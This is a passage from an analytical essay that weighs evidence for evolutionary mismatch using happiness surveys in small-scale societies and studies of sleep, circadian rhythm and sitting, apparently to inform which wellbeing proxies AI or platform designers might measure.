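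*Evolutionary Recurrent Decision Model in Developing Adaptive and Maladaptive Behaviors* (2026) places a simulated decision-maker with limited reasoning in environments unlike ancestral ones, to test whether this is enough to reproduce patterns of behaviour that researchers have observed in people. Such a simulation can show that mismatch could produce a pattern, but other causes might produce the same one. The model is about mental health, not what an AI system should optimize.

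### Definition, evidence and search

A designer could use mismatch findings in three quite different ways.

The most ambitious use of mismatch findings is to define wellbeing as the extent to which a person's evolved traits work as they did in the ancestral environment. A system built on this definition would count contraception as reducing wellbeing. The definition also has to answer the objection that it commits the naturalistic fallacy.

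A mismatch finding can also be used more modestly, as evidence that some condition reduces wellbeing, without changing what "wellbeing" means. The argument from unreliable choice requires only this use.

Designers could also use mismatch just to look for things worth measuring. Suppose a researcher suspects that bright screens at night disrupt an evolved response to darkness. A platform could then record late-night use and check whether it predicts how people say they are doing weeks later. If the suspicion is wrong, the platform has lost only the effort of checking.

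A calculation shows how much the evidential use can achieve. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that a video app is about to introduce a new feature, and that 20% of features like it harm users, which makes the odds of harm 1 to 4. Researchers then produce a plausible mismatch account of why this one would be harmful. Suppose that they can do so for 60% of harmful features and for 30% of harmless ones. By Bayes' rule:

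odds of harm after the account = odds before × (0.6 / 0.3) = 1/4 × 2 = 1/2

The account raises the probability of harm from 20% to 33% (odds of 1 to 2), which might justify an experiment or a cautious launch.

Now suppose the company runs a large randomised trial, which detects 80% of harmful features and raises a false alarm for 2% of harmless ones. A positive result multiplies the odds that a feature is harmful by 0.8/0.02 = 40, and a negative result multiplies them by 0.2/0.98, or about 0.2.

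| | Probability of harm without the mismatch account | Probability of harm with it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 20% | 33% |
| After a trial that finds harm | 91% | 95% |
| After a trial that finds none | 5% | 9% |

The mismatch account adds 13 percentage points before the trial but only about 4 afterwards, whatever the result. By then it is unlikely to change what the company should do.

The result depends heavily on the 30%. If researchers could give an equally good account of 60% of harmless features too, having an account would leave the probability at 20%. Yong and colleagues require that a mismatch involve conditions unlike those in which the trait evolved, but almost everything on a phone meets that requirement, so novelty alone is weak evidence of harm. The calculation also assumes that the account and the trial are independent evidence. Researchers who worked out their account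 after seeing signs of harm would be counting the same evidence twice.

### Is the evolutionary history needed?

A sceptic could accept that behaviour is a poor guide to wellbeing and still see no use for evolutionary research. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately leave open why people have impulsive selves, and their results hold whatever the reason. They suggest ways of detecting the problem without a theory of its origins. A platform could ask people how much time they want to spend on it and compare their answers with the time they do spend. In the example above, people would want to watch 5 videos but would watch 10, so the company running the platform would know that its content was too moreish.

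Other researchers have found things to measure without using evolutionary theory. Denton and colleagues draw on psychology and studies of how people use computers to identify four areas that AI may gradually harm: thinking, relationships, emotional life, and sense of identity and agency. They worry, for example, that an AI companion that never shows anger or disappointment may leave its users less able to tolerate people who do.

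Self-control models have a gap that mismatch research might help to fill. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a user's reflective self knows what a visit to a platform is worth. But some harms are too slow or too obscure for anyone to notice, however carefully they reflect. A child who becomes short-sighted after years of playing indoors has no reason to regret any particular afternoon, so a survey about regret would miss the problem. A researcher comparing modern childhood with the conditions in which eyes evolved would at least list daylight as a difference.

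Mismatch findings may also help designers predict which content will be moreish before they have any data on it. The model describes what happens when p is high, but not which videos have a high p. Evolutionary reasoning suggests looking at cues that people respond to strongly and that are now easy to fake, such as signs of prestige.

This reply supports using mismatch to search for variables more than using it as evidence of harm. Temptation may not be a modern problem. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, consider why evolution might produce people whose satisfaction depends on tempting options they did not choose, and argue that this apparent defect could be the best available design. If so, people also struggled with self-control in ancestral environments, and an evolutionary explanation of an impulse would not show that anything has gone wrong since.

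Researchers using ordinary epidemiology might also have put daylight on the list. Evidence that the evolutionary approach finds harms that other methods miss would count in its favour. Researchers could look for such evidence by choosing one set of variables from mismatch hypotheses and another from a general list, such as Denton and colleagues', and comparing how well each set predicts users' wellbeing months later.

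## How is a mismatch claim tested, and against which societies?

A mismatch claim compares a modern environment with an ancestral one that has usually disappeared. To show that office work or a social media feed harms people through mismatch, researchers need evidence that people do badly under modern conditions and that the same traits did less harm where they evolved. Their evidence about the ancestral environment often comes from small-scale societies, communities that live mainly by foraging, herding or small farming.

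### Three criteria

Lea, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility*, set three criteria for calling a disease a mismatch:

1. The condition is more common or more severe in the novel environment than in the ancestral one.
2. Some environmental variable that differs between the two, such as diet, helps to explain the condition.
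3. A molecular or physiological mechanism leads from the change in the environment to the condition.

A difference in disease rates between two societies is not enough to show a mismatch, because societies also differ in many other ways, including sanitation, medical care and age structure, which Lea and colleagues mention. In industrial countries, most chronic diseases become more common with age, so a population in which more people reach 70 will have more chronic disease regardless of diet.

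Even when the difference is real, researchers can pick out the wrong variable. The usual explanation of short sight, for example, is too little time outdoors, but *Stranger in a strange land* (Morris, 2018) cites a study that found a stronger association with vitamin D levels than with time outdoors. Other researchers still think time outdoors is more likely to be what protects against it. If vitamin D were the cause, a supplement might work as well as going outside.

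### Heart disease

Lea and colleagues apply their criteria mainly to cardiovascular disease, the leading cause of death worldwide. Subsistence groups have very low rates of it, and their blood pressure and cholesterol barely rise with age. Researchers have also found effects of industrialisation within single populations, such as the Turkana of Kenya, some of whom have moved to towns while others still herd animals. These comparisons are valuable because people from one group share more ancestry and culture than people from two different countries do.

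Physical activity is the best-supported environmental cause. People in subsistence communities get 5 to 10 times as much each day as adults in industrial countries. Exercise makes arteries more elastic and reduces inflammation. People in industrial countries who are as active as foragers have similarly low rates of heart disease. Lea and colleagues think diet and social conditions matter too.

They are much stricter about genetic mechanisms, where they look for a gene variant that natural selection favoured or preserved in the past and that now damages health in the new environment. They know of only a handful of clear cases. For example, variants of the gene APOL1 protect against trypanosomes, the parasites that cause sleeping sickness, and are common in African populations. In African Americans, the same variants raise the risk of kidney disease.

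A variant of the gene CREBRF, found in Samoans, is a less clear example. It shows signs of past selection, and in laboratory cells it reduces energy use and increases fat storage, which would have been useful when food was scarce. Carriers have 1.3 times the usual risk of obesity, but their risk of type 2 diabetes is lower by a factor of 1.6, so it isn't clear that the variant is bad for them overall.

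The shortage of genetic cases is weak evidence against mismatch. Most chronic diseases involve many genes with small effects, and small-scale societies can't supply the hundreds of thousands of participants that geneticists would like. Researchers also identify a variant's effects by comparing people who carry it with people who don't, so they can't detect the effects of a variant that everybody carries.

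This limitation matters for psychological claims. If all humans have an evolved need for company, researchers cannot detect it by comparing genotypes. To show a mechanism for loneliness or the appeal of novelty, they will have to rely on physiology and experiments.

### From insects to envy

The experiments on aquatic insects and solar panels come close to a complete test. According to Lloyd and colleagues, a team led by Gábor Horváth measured the polarised light from panels and water, let several species choose between surfaces, and then added white borders that made the panels much less attractive to the insects.

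Adding the borders tested the explanation directly. If the panels' warmth had attracted the insects, for example, a thin white border should have made little difference. Researchers also did not need to reconstruct the ancestral environment, because ponds still exist. The harm was clear too, because the insects' offspring died.

Psychological claims have few of these advantages. Lerman, for example, suggests that people evolved to watch and copy successful individuals, and that feeds full of idealised lives therefore make them envious. The mismatched trait might be attention to prestige, a habit of comparing oneself with others, or envy itself, and each is a different hypothesis. If attention to prestige is the problem, hiding follower counts might help, but it would do little for someone who compares their body with every body they see.

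Lloyd and colleagues find the same difficulty in atherosclerosis, the build-up of fatty deposits in the arteries. The disease may hardly have existed in the ancestral environment, so it can't itself be the trait that evolved there. Researchers have to find out which older traits combine with which parts of modern life to produce it. They also have to rule out other explanations, including infection, ageing and side effects of otherwise useful traits.

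The ancestral environment is harder to establish for envy than for diet. Bones and tools can help researchers work out what people ate, but not how often they compared themselves with a more successful neighbour. Lloyd and colleagues point out that even for diet, researchers must decide which population they mean. It could be the small one that spread out of Africa about 60,000 years ago, or a regional one that has eaten a particular diet for 3,000 or 40,000 years.

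The harm is also harder to identify. Envy is unpleasant, but it may be an evolved response working normally, as anxiety can be. The harm researchers do measure may not be a loss of wellbeing. Bourrat and Griffiths, in *The Idea of Mismatch in Evolutionary Medicine*, argue that explicit definitions of mismatch in evolutionary medicine are consistently based on biological fitness. They expect researchers to describe mismatch as a loss of subjective wellbeing mainly in popular writing. A developer who takes a well-tested mismatch from the medical literature may therefore find that nobody has measured its effect on wellbeing.

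### Just-so stories

Critics of evolutionary explanations, including the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, have compared them to Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories*, children's tales about how the leopard got its spots and the camel its hump. They worry that anyone with some imagination can invent a past that explains the present, and that too little evidence survives to disprove it.

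Lloyd and colleagues reply that "just-so story" is another name for an untested hypothesis. Every hypothesis starts out untested, and they see no reason why evolutionary ones should be harder to test than others. Evidence about the past is hard to get in any historical science. They also see the many hypotheses that evolutionary theory suggests as a point in its favour. A doctor who suspects that atherosclerosis is a mismatch, for example, will think to look at foods that are common now but were once rare, compare populations with different diets, and run dietary trials. Lloyd and colleagues believe that mismatch probably causes a substantial part of human misery, so they consider the difficult cases worth the effort.

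Lloyd and colleagues set a demanding standard for a well-established case of mismatch. Researchers should specify the population and the trait, and show that the trait existed in the ancestral environment. They should give evidence that it does harm now, explain the mechanism, and ideally show that the trait is inherited. If they claim the trait was once an adaptation, they need evidence that it used to improve survival or reproduction. Few hypotheses will have support on every point, so Lloyd and colleagues treat confirmation as a matter of degree.

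This is a good defence of mismatch research, and it supports using mismatch to decide what to study. It gives less support for treating an untested hypothesis as evidence of harm, because a theory that easily generates hypotheses may generate them for harmless app features as well as harmful ones.

Testing can also confirm the harm without confirming the evolutionary history. Suppose a platform hides follower counts for a random half of its users, and they become less envious than the other half. That would be good evidence that the counts cause envy, but it would fit equally well whether people evolved to care about popularity or learned to at school.

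Morris proposes defining mismatch without reference to the ancestral environment, as a gap between an organism's actual environment and its optimal one, where its fitness would be highest. Researchers would no longer have to reconstruct the past, and small-scale societies would lose their special status as a reference point. But researchers would have to work out what the optimal environment is, and it may never have existed. The definition is also still based on fitness, so a designer interested in wellbeing would have to replace fitness with another measure.

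### Mismatches that arise within a lifetime

Griffiths and Bourrat distinguish evolutionary mismatch from developmental mismatch, in which an individual develops in a way that suits one environment and then lives in another.

Researchers have proposed both genetic and developmental mismatch as explanations of type 2 diabetes. In 1962 the geneticist James Neel suggested that some people have a "thrifty genotype", genes adapted to scarce food that cause disease when food is plentiful. Thirty years later, Nicholas Hales and David Barker proposed a "thrifty phenotype" instead. They argued that a fetus with a poorly nourished mother develops a metabolism suited to scarcity, which makes diabetes more likely if the child grows up with plenty to eat.

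Lloyd and colleagues describe a famine whose effects fit the developmental account. Towards the end of the Second World War, the German occupiers of the Netherlands caused a seven-month famine. Decades later, people who had been in the womb at the time had more diet-related disease than people born earlier or later. Those exposed in the womb probably differed little genetically from people born a year or two before them.

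The two kinds of mismatch can occur together. If a change in the environment breaks the link between early cues and later conditions, many people will develop in ways that don't suit their later lives. But developmental mismatch also happens in ancestral environments. Griffiths and Bourrat give the example of a water flea that grows protective armour when it detects chemicals from predators. If it ends up in a pool without predators, it has wasted resources that it could have put into reproduction. This can happen even when nothing about the pool is new to the species, because cues are imperfect and even the best possible rule for responding to them sometimes gives the wrong result.

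The same can happen over shorter periods. An animal that releases more cortisol, a stress hormone, at signs of danger is worse off for it if there is no danger. Natural selection can favour many such false alarms if missing one real threat would be worse.

A poor fit between someone's reactions and their circumstances is not in itself evidence against modern life. A person who grew up amid violence may remain watchful in a safe city, and a forager who moved from a dangerous valley to a peaceful one might do the same. A developer can change a default setting for all users when a feature of modern life affects almost everyone, but an AI assistant would have to know something about the person to help with a problem that comes from their childhood.

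### Do people in small-scale societies report better lives?

If modern conditions make people's lives go badly, one might expect people living under older conditions to be more satisfied. Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues (2024), in *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes*, asked 2,966 people in 19 small communities around the world to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10. Only 64% of households had any cash income. According to Neuroscience News, the average was 6.8. The lowest community averaged 5.1, and four averaged more than 8, which is typical of Scandinavian countries in other polls.

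The researchers wanted to know whether people need high incomes to be satisfied, and the survey is good evidence that they don't. The results are much weaker evidence of mismatch, because Lea and colleagues' criteria require people to do worse in the novel environment, and average satisfaction in these communities was only similar to that in rich countries. The communities also differed from one another by about three points, so living in a small-scale society does not guarantee a satisfying life. In McGill University's *Surprising new evidence on happiness and wealth* (2024), the researchers say they do not know why satisfaction is so high in some places. Galbraith mentions social support, spirituality and connections to nature as possible reasons.

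In *Happy without money*, Miñarro, Reyes-García and colleagues (2021) found a pattern that looks more like mismatch. In the communities they studied, life satisfaction was highest where people used money least, and three measures of subjective wellbeing gave consistent results. But the communities were in only two countries, and people who use little money differ from their neighbours in other ways.

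The Hadza of northern Tanzania, some of whom still live mainly by hunting and gathering, are a closer stand-in for ancestral foragers than most groups. Frackowiak, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues (2020), in *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People*, asked 145 Hadza and 156 Poles four questions about how happy they were, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The Hadza scored much higher, by about 1.25 standard deviations. Older Poles were less happy than younger ones, while age made no significant difference among the Hadza.

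The choice of Poland as the comparison matters greatly. The Hadza averaged 5.83. Frackowiak and colleagues list averages from earlier studies that used the same questions, ranging from 4.02 in a Russian sample to 5.62 in an American one and 5.68 in a Mexican one. The gap between Russia and Mexico is about eleven times the gap between Mexico and the Hadza. Someone who compared the Hadza only with Mexicans would have concluded that hunting and gathering makes little difference to happiness.

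The scores may also not mean the same thing in both groups. The researchers found that two of the four questions worked differently for Hadza and Poles, so they could justify the comparison only by letting their statistical model treat those two questions differently in each group. They recruited participants through other participants, so neither sample is necessarily representative. They were confident that the Hadza understood the questions, but did not test this by repeating any of them.

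### Three societies and a conversion problem

For *Happy just because*, Reyes-García, Gallois and colleagues (2021) interviewed 474 adults from three societies that combine foraging with farming: the Tsimane' of the Bolivian Amazon, the Baka of Cameroon and the Punan of Indonesian Borneo. Participants rated their lives from "very bad" (0) to "very good" (4), up to four times over a year. The average was 2.57, which the researchers call slightly above neutral, and "good" was the most common answer in all three societies.

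They also compared the results with national averages on a scale from 0 to 10, and concluded that the Baka were more satisfied than other people in their country while the Tsimane' and Punan were less satisfied. But their converted scores are exactly twice the originals. Doubling a scale that runs from 0 to 4 gives one that runs from 0 to 8, so even someone who answered "very good" every time would score only 8 out of 10. The correct multiplier is 2.5, and using it changes the result:

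| Society | Average (0–4) | Score as published | Score multiplied by 2.5 | National average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baka | 2.73 | 5.46 | 6.8 | 4.24 |
| Tsimane' | 2.51 | 5.02 | 6.3 | 6.02 |
| Punan | 2.31 | 4.62 | 5.8 | 5.37 |

With the corrected scores, all three societies are above their national averages, although the Tsimane' and Punan are only slightly above. The comparison is still rough, because people may not treat "good" on a list of five answers as equivalent to 7.5 out of 10. Whether these societies appear happier than their neighbours therefore depends on how researchers convert the five answers to scores out of 10, a choice unrelated to how people live.

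The reasons people gave for their ratings are more informative. Health was the most common reason among the Punan and Tsimane', and the most common specific one among the Baka. Tsimane' participants also often mentioned their social lives and whether they had enough food. People explained low ratings much more often than high ones. Reyes-García and colleagues suggest that moderate happiness may be the normal human state, and that the largest gains might come from removing whatever makes people unhappy.

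The Baka were most satisfied, averaging 2.9, in the season when they go to forest camps to hunt and collect honey. The average was 2.06 in the season when they clear fields. But food is also scarce and the workload is at its peak in the clearing season, and only 46 people answered the survey then, so the difference may not show that foraging suits people better than farming.

### Depression and age among the Tsimane'

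Close-knit villages don't protect everyone from depression. Gurven, Buoro and colleagues (2024), in *Subjective well-being across the life course among non-industrialized populations*, asked 1,872 Tsimane' adults about 16 symptoms of depression and found that older people scored higher than younger ones. But in many rich countries, researchers have found that wellbeing improves after middle age. Gurven and colleagues suggest that pensions and health care may explain the difference. A Tsimane' farmer who becomes too frail to work depends on relatives and may feel like a burden to them.

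When the team followed 686 adults over time and compared each person's depression scores with their own earlier ones, the effect of age was no longer statistically significant. The difference between old and young may therefore come partly from differences between generations. The number of doctor-diagnosed conditions accounted for more of the variation in depression scores (16%) than age did (11%). People also tended to have higher scores if they lacked social support, were in conflict with close relatives or did not have enough food.

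These scores come only from the Tsimane', so they can't show whether depression is more or less common in industrial countries. They do show that some of its likely causes, including loneliness and family conflict, are not unique to modern life. Gurven and colleagues also consider the hypothesis that low mood evolved because it helps people think through difficult problems or prompts others to help them. If so, some depression would be a response to hardship in any environment.

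The same team analysed a survey of almost 7,000 people who live off forests in 23 low-income countries. About 49% rated their lives as good and 29% as not good. Wealthier and better-educated people were more satisfied, as were people who trusted their neighbours and had someone to turn to for help. The results on trust and help fit the idea that people do well in close communities, but those on wealth and education are harder to reconcile with the idea that people do best when they live as their ancestors did.

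### Gatherer ancestry

Basilico (2026), in *Gatherer ancestry associated with national happiness*, estimated the share of the population descended from gatherers in each of 102 countries. He used an atlas of 1,265 societies to identify those that had lived mainly by gathering, and matched them to the languages people speak today. Reported happiness was higher in countries with a larger share of gatherer descendants, even after he adjusted for income, continent and several historical differences.

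People of gatherer descent make up an average of 0.048% of a country's population, or about one person in 2,000, and at most 1.26%. Basilico estimates that a one-standard-deviation increase in this share goes with a rise of 0.05 in national happiness, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet if everyone of gatherer descent in an average country went from complete misery to complete happiness, the national average would rise by only about 0.0005, so their own happiness can't explain the result.

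Basilico suggests that gatherer cultures may have influenced the rest of the population, but he warns that another difference between countries could be responsible and advises against a causal interpretation. Because the shares are so small, a few unusual countries could produce the whole pattern. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because he gives the standard deviation as 0.18% in one place and 0.4% in another. The predicted rise would be about 0.02 with the lower figure.

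Even a solid correlation would be odd evidence for mismatch. In an industrial country, the descendants of gatherers live in the same novel environment as everyone else. If their ancestors took up farming later, they have had less time to adapt to what followed farming, so a genetic account would predict that they do worse. Basilico's results fit better with a theory about habits and values that parents pass on to their children.

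### Problems with using living societies

Lea and colleagues stress that no living society is an ancestral one. Most Tsimane' now live in permanent villages with schools, many Baka have settled along logging roads in the past 50 years, and many Punan earn regular wages. These groups have histories as long as anyone else's, and some have suffered discrimination or lost land. The ancestral environment also differs from trait to trait, so a group may be a good stand-in for one trait but a poor one for another. Tsimane' farmers are very active, which makes them useful for studying heart health, but their settled villages may be a poor guide to how nomadic foragers dealt with quarrels.

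Questionnaire answers are also hard to compare across societies. Reyes-García and colleagues note that people in some cultures consider it offensive or unlucky to express happiness openly. Participants in their own study gave no reason for 41% of their ratings, and a few said they had never thought about the question before. A difference of half a point between two societies could easily come from translation or norms of politeness.

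Differences in illness and mortality can bias the comparison in either direction. If unhappy people are more likely to die early, life in a society where many people die young will look better than it is, because researchers can interview only the survivors. On the other hand, untreated illness makes people less satisfied and could hide the benefits of having relatives nearby or spending the day outdoors.

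Comparisons within one group avoid some of these problems. Frackowiak and colleagues cite a study of the Himba, a herding people in Namibia, in which rural Himba were more satisfied with their lives than Himba who had moved to towns. Both groups were more satisfied than a sample of British adults. Rural and urban Himba share a language and many customs, but those who moved may have been less satisfied to begin with.

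A deeper difficulty is that overall satisfaction reflects everything about a society at once. Industrial life brings vaccines and reliable food as well as office chairs and crowded social media feeds. People in rich countries could be more satisfied overall and still suffer from a mismatch in how they sleep or socialise, or they could be less satisfied for reasons unrelated to mismatch. Someone choosing what an AI system should measure needs separate evidence about each condition, which even a perfect ranking of societies by happiness would not provide.

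In an ongoing survey that Gurven and colleagues cite, almost three quarters of Tsimane' aged 55 and over said that older people's lives are better now than in the distant past.

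## What do the findings on sleep and sedentary work show?

In motion-sensor studies, hunter-gatherers and small-scale farmers do not seem to sleep longer than people in rich countries, and the Hadza rest for about as many hours a day as Americans do. People in these societies do appear to keep a stronger daily rhythm, and they certainly move more. Many people believe that modern life has cut their sleep short and keeps them sitting for hours that their ancestors spent on the move, but the results don't fit either belief well. Those beliefs would support a wellbeing proxy that simply counts hours asleep and hours seated.

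### Hours of sleep

The usual explanation for short sleep is that electric light and screens keep people up while work gets them out of bed. Some researchers have claimed that people in many countries sleep one to two hours less than people did 50 to 100 years ago. Records from before electric lighting are anecdotal, so *Are humans facing a sleep epidemic or enlightenment?* (Samson and McKinnon, 2025) compares living societies instead. It pools 54 studies of 5,101 adults in 21 countries. All of the studies measured sleep with laboratory recordings or a motion sensor on the wrist, rather than relying only on people's own estimates.

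People in industrial societies slept about 7.1 hours a night and people elsewhere about 6.4. After adjusting for age, sex and country, Samson and McKinnon estimated the difference at 45 minutes, with a 95% interval from 5 to 86 minutes. People in industrial societies also slept for 88% of their time in bed, compared with 74% elsewhere.

The popular claim therefore seems to have the direction wrong, but the figure of 45 minutes is uncertain. Only ten of the groups were non-industrial, and only three of those were foragers. The standard deviation in sleep between countries was about 44 minutes, about as large as the gap. Smit, Broesch and colleagues (2019), in *Sleep timing and duration in indigenous villages with and without electric lighting*, mention a farming society in Papua New Guinea, which is not among Samson and McKinnon's 21 countries, where people slept about 8.4 hours. Samson and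 McKinnon may have had a good reason to leave that group out, but adding it to ten groups that average 6.4 hours would raise the average to nearly 6.6.

San foragers and the Tsimane' sleep 53 to 56 minutes longer in winter, according to *Shining evolutionary light on human sleep and sleep disorders* (Nunn, Samson and Krystal, 2016). Measuring sleep in a different season could therefore change the result by more than the whole difference between industrial and non-industrial societies.

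The gap is also much smaller in a direct comparison of four groups by McKinnon, Shattuck and Samson (2022), in *Sound reasons for unsound sleep*. Everyone wore a wrist sensor, though not the same model:

| Group | Hours in bed | Hours awake during the night | Hours asleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza foragers | 9.16 | 2.44 | 6.24 |
| Malagasy farmers | 9.05 | 1.93 | 6.57 |
| Hispanic Americans | 7.60 | 0.86 | 6.67 |
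| Non-Hispanic white Americans | 7.14 | 0.69 | 6.44 |

The Malagasy farmers slept 8 minutes longer than the white Americans, and the largest gap, between the Hadza and the Hispanic Americans, was 26 minutes. The Americans were older on average, which may have shortened their sleep. It is fairly safe to conclude that people in industrial societies don't sleep less than foragers and small farmers, but it is less certain whether they sleep more.

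Even a reliable figure for how long our ancestors slept would be a poor target. Humans sleep less than any other primate, and Samson and McKinnon suggest that short sleep gave our ancestors more time to learn skills and build social ties. That may have increased their reproductive success without being best for their health. An assistant that aimed for the average in small-scale societies would recommend 6.4 hours a night, but the US National Sleep Foundation recommends seven to nine for most adults.

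Sleep efficiency, the share of time in bed that a person spends asleep, would be an even stranger choice if the aim were to match ancestral conditions. The Hadza were awake for almost two and a half hours a night. McKinnon and colleagues think that brief awakenings evolved to help people watch for danger. In an earlier 20-day study of one Hadza community, everyone was asleep at the same time for only 18 minutes in total. Among the Hispanic Americans, those who saw violence as a bigger problem in their neighbourhood spent more of the night awake.

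McKinnon and colleagues propose that this vigilance is now mismatched, because harmless traffic noise can trigger it in a safe bedroom. That may explain some people's insomnia. But waking at night doesn't meet Lea and colleagues' first criterion for a mismatch, because it is far more common among the Hadza than among the Americans. A sleep app that scored users on sleep efficiency would rate most Hadza poorly for what may be normal human sleep.

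### The strength of daily rhythms

The case for mismatch is stronger for the body clock. Light reaching the eyes sets a master clock in the brain. Evening light delays the clock, and light late in the night and early in the morning moves it forward. People who spend the day indoors and the evening under lamps get less contrast in light between day and night than their ancestors did, so their clocks may keep poorer time.

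Samson and McKinnon tested this idea with the circadian function index, which researchers calculate from about a week of wrist-sensor data. It has three components:

- **Interdaily stability (IS)** is how closely one day's pattern of activity resembles the next. It runs from 0 for random movement to 1 for identical days.
- **Intradaily variability (IV)** is how much a person switches between rest and activity within a day. It runs from 0 for one smooth rise and fall to about 2 for random movement.
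- **Relative amplitude (RA)** is the contrast between the most active ten hours (M10) and the least active five (L5), or (M10 − L5) / (M10 + L5).

Since a high IV indicates a broken-up day, researchers invert it and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. The index is the average of the three:

CFI = [IS + (1 − IV/2) + RA] / 3

On a scale where 0 means no daily rhythm and 1 means a perfect one, 93 people in non-industrial societies averaged 0.70 and 773 people in the United States averaged 0.63. After adjusting for age and sex, Samson and McKinnon estimated the difference at 0.06, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.08. That is almost one standard deviation among the Americans, which is large for this kind of research. The groups' scores still overlapped a great deal, ranging from 0.44 to 0.93 in the non-industrial societies and from 0.36 to 0.86 in the United States.

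The narrow interval makes the result look more certain than it is. Samson and McKinnon allowed for differences between countries when they analyzed sleep duration, and found that those differences were large, but they didn't allow for them when they analyzed the index. They treated the 93 people as independent evidence about non-industrial life, although these people came from only a handful of societies, and every industrial participant lived in one country. They also report a standard deviation of 0.01 for the non-industrial group, which is impossible for 93 scores spread so widely and may be a standard error. They call for data on more populations at different latitudes and on the seasons.

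The index also depends on how physically active people are. Suppose a farmer and an office worker keep the same hours, and both average 25 movement counts in their quietest five hours. In their most active ten hours, the farmer averages 500 counts and the office worker 200. These figures are invented, though the farmer's are close to what Smit and colleagues recorded in the Pacific. The farmer's relative amplitude is 475/525, or 0.90, and the office worker's is 175/225, or 0.78. If their other two components are equal, their scores on the index will differ by 0.04, more than half of the gap that Samson and McKinnon found. Some of what looks like a weak body clock in Americans could therefore be an effect of desk work.

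### Villages with and without electric light

Smit and colleagues compared people on Tanna, an island in Vanuatu, who share a way of life but differ in access to electricity. The power grid reaches villages on the coast but not those a few kilometres inland. The researchers analysed about a week of wrist-sensor data from 39 adults in villages with electricity and 43 in villages without, none of whom used an alarm clock.

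People in the villages with electricity fell asleep 23 minutes later, got up at about the same time and slept 28 minutes less a night (7.4 hours against 7.9). Most of the difference came from breastfeeding mothers, who slept 65 minutes less if they had electricity, perhaps because they turned on a light to look after their babies. Sleep did not differ significantly between the two kinds of village for men or for other women. People with electricity also napped more often, and once Smit and colleagues added naps to night-time sleep, the difference between the villages was no longer statistically significant.

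Only one of the three components of the circadian function index, intradaily variability, differed significantly between villages with and without electricity. It averaged 0.73 with electricity and 0.63 without, so people with electric light had more broken-up days. Smit and colleagues did not calculate the index, but their averages imply values of about 0.69 with electricity and 0.72 without. If these estimates are right, villagers with electric light still have stronger rhythms than the Americans in Samson and McKinnon's data.

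This is some evidence that lamps affect sleep, but it is a weak test of modern life as a whole. Both groups spent their days outdoors in bright light, and most people in the villages without electricity used small solar lamps every evening. The villages also differed in other ways. Farming was the main daily activity for 93% of people inland but only 41% on the coast, and the coastal villages were closer to schools, so some mothers had to get up early. A trial that moved office workers' desks next to windows, or dimmed their lights at night, would come closer to testing the mismatch hypothesis.

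### Does better sleep make people better off?

Neither comparison can show that a strong daily rhythm improves wellbeing. Samson and McKinnon had no data on how participants felt. Smit and colleagues asked people whether they slept enough, and more than 60% in both kinds of village thought they did.

Samson and McKinnon cite studies that link weak daily rhythms to fatigue, depressive symptoms, dementia and earlier death. But depression or illness could also weaken these rhythms by keeping people in bed during the day and awake at night. Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers disturbed the timing of people's sleep. According to Samson and McKinnon, poor timing increased inflammation and the risk of diabetes beyond what lost sleep could explain. These results support a causal effect on physical health, but they don't show how much happier people would be if they went to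 bed at the same time every night.

The evidence on how long people should sleep doesn't depend on evolutionary claims. Nunn and colleagues cite experiments on the importance of sleep for memory, attention and decision-making, and they report that sleep deprivation causes 20% of serious car accidents in the United States. Smit and colleagues cite experiments in which restricting sleep contributed to metabolic disorders, and they put the best duration for adults at about seven hours. A person can keep a regular schedule and still sleep too little, for example by going to bed at two and getting up at six every day.

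An AI developer therefore has different reasons to care about regular sleep timing and hours slept. The case for regular timing rests on a mismatch hypothesis, a known mechanism and a tentative difference between societies. Ordinary medical research supports measuring hours slept, and comparisons with small-scale societies add nothing to that support. The experiments mostly show what happens when people lose sleep. They are weaker evidence that someone who already sleeps seven hours would benefit from an eighth, so a proxy that kept rewarding longer sleep would go beyond what they show.

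### Sitting still

Living apes rest for up to ten hours a day, and the earliest members of the human lineage probably did the same, according to *Sedentary behavior and cardiovascular disease risk*. Our ancestors became much more active once they began to hunt and gather, some 2.5 million years ago. They probably still rested, because saving energy is useful when food takes hard work to get.

For *Sitting, squatting, and the evolutionary biology of human inactivity* (2020), Raichlen, Pontzer and colleagues asked 28 Hadza adults to wear motion sensors taped to their thighs for eight days. These adults got nearly all their food from the wild and spent about 9.9 waking hours a day neither standing nor walking. In similar measurements, people sat for 9.3 hours a day in the Netherlands, 9.0 in the United States and 8.8 in Australia.

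The Hadza didn't get up much more often, either. They switched between resting and being on their feet about 50 times a day, compared with about 38 times for Europeans in a large study. But their average spell of rest was longer, at 15 minutes compared with 11. An app that reminds people to stand up every half hour may be good for them, but its designers can't claim that it restores the rhythm of a forager's day.

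The Hadza do rest differently, seldom sitting as people do on chairs. An observer recorded the posture of everyone in camp once an hour, making 2,396 observations in total. People were squatting in about 18% of the observations of rest and kneeling in 12.5%. Raichlen and colleagues also used electrodes to measure activity in participants' leg muscles. Some muscles were 20 to 40% as active during squatting as during walking, well above the level for sitting in a chair. Marks on ancient shin bones, which are unusually direct evidence about an ancestral habit, suggest that *Homo erectus* and Neanderthals squatted too.

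Raichlen and colleagues developed the inactivity mismatch hypothesis from these results. They propose that human bodies evolved to have some muscle activity throughout the day, even at rest. Idle muscles need little fuel, so they may produce less of an enzyme that breaks down fat in the blood. The Hadza have very low cholesterol despite long hours of rest, and Raichlen and colleagues think squatting and kneeling may help explain this.

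However, squatting and kneeling account for only about three of the ten hours. The Hadza spend most of their resting time sitting on the ground, and the two ground-sitting postures the researchers tested required no more leg-muscle activity than sitting in a chair. Exercise and diet alone could explain the Hadza's low cholesterol. Raichlen and colleagues accept that the health effects of these postures still need experimental testing.

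They also summarise trials in which people interrupted long periods of sitting. Breaks for walking or other light activity improved blood markers of heart disease and diabetes risk, while standing breaks had mixed results. In one trial of people with type 2 diabetes, breaking up the day with standing and light activity improved their response to insulin more than a session of exercise did. These trials tested short interruptions and measured the body's short-term reactions, so they provide little evidence about whether standing desks make staff happier.

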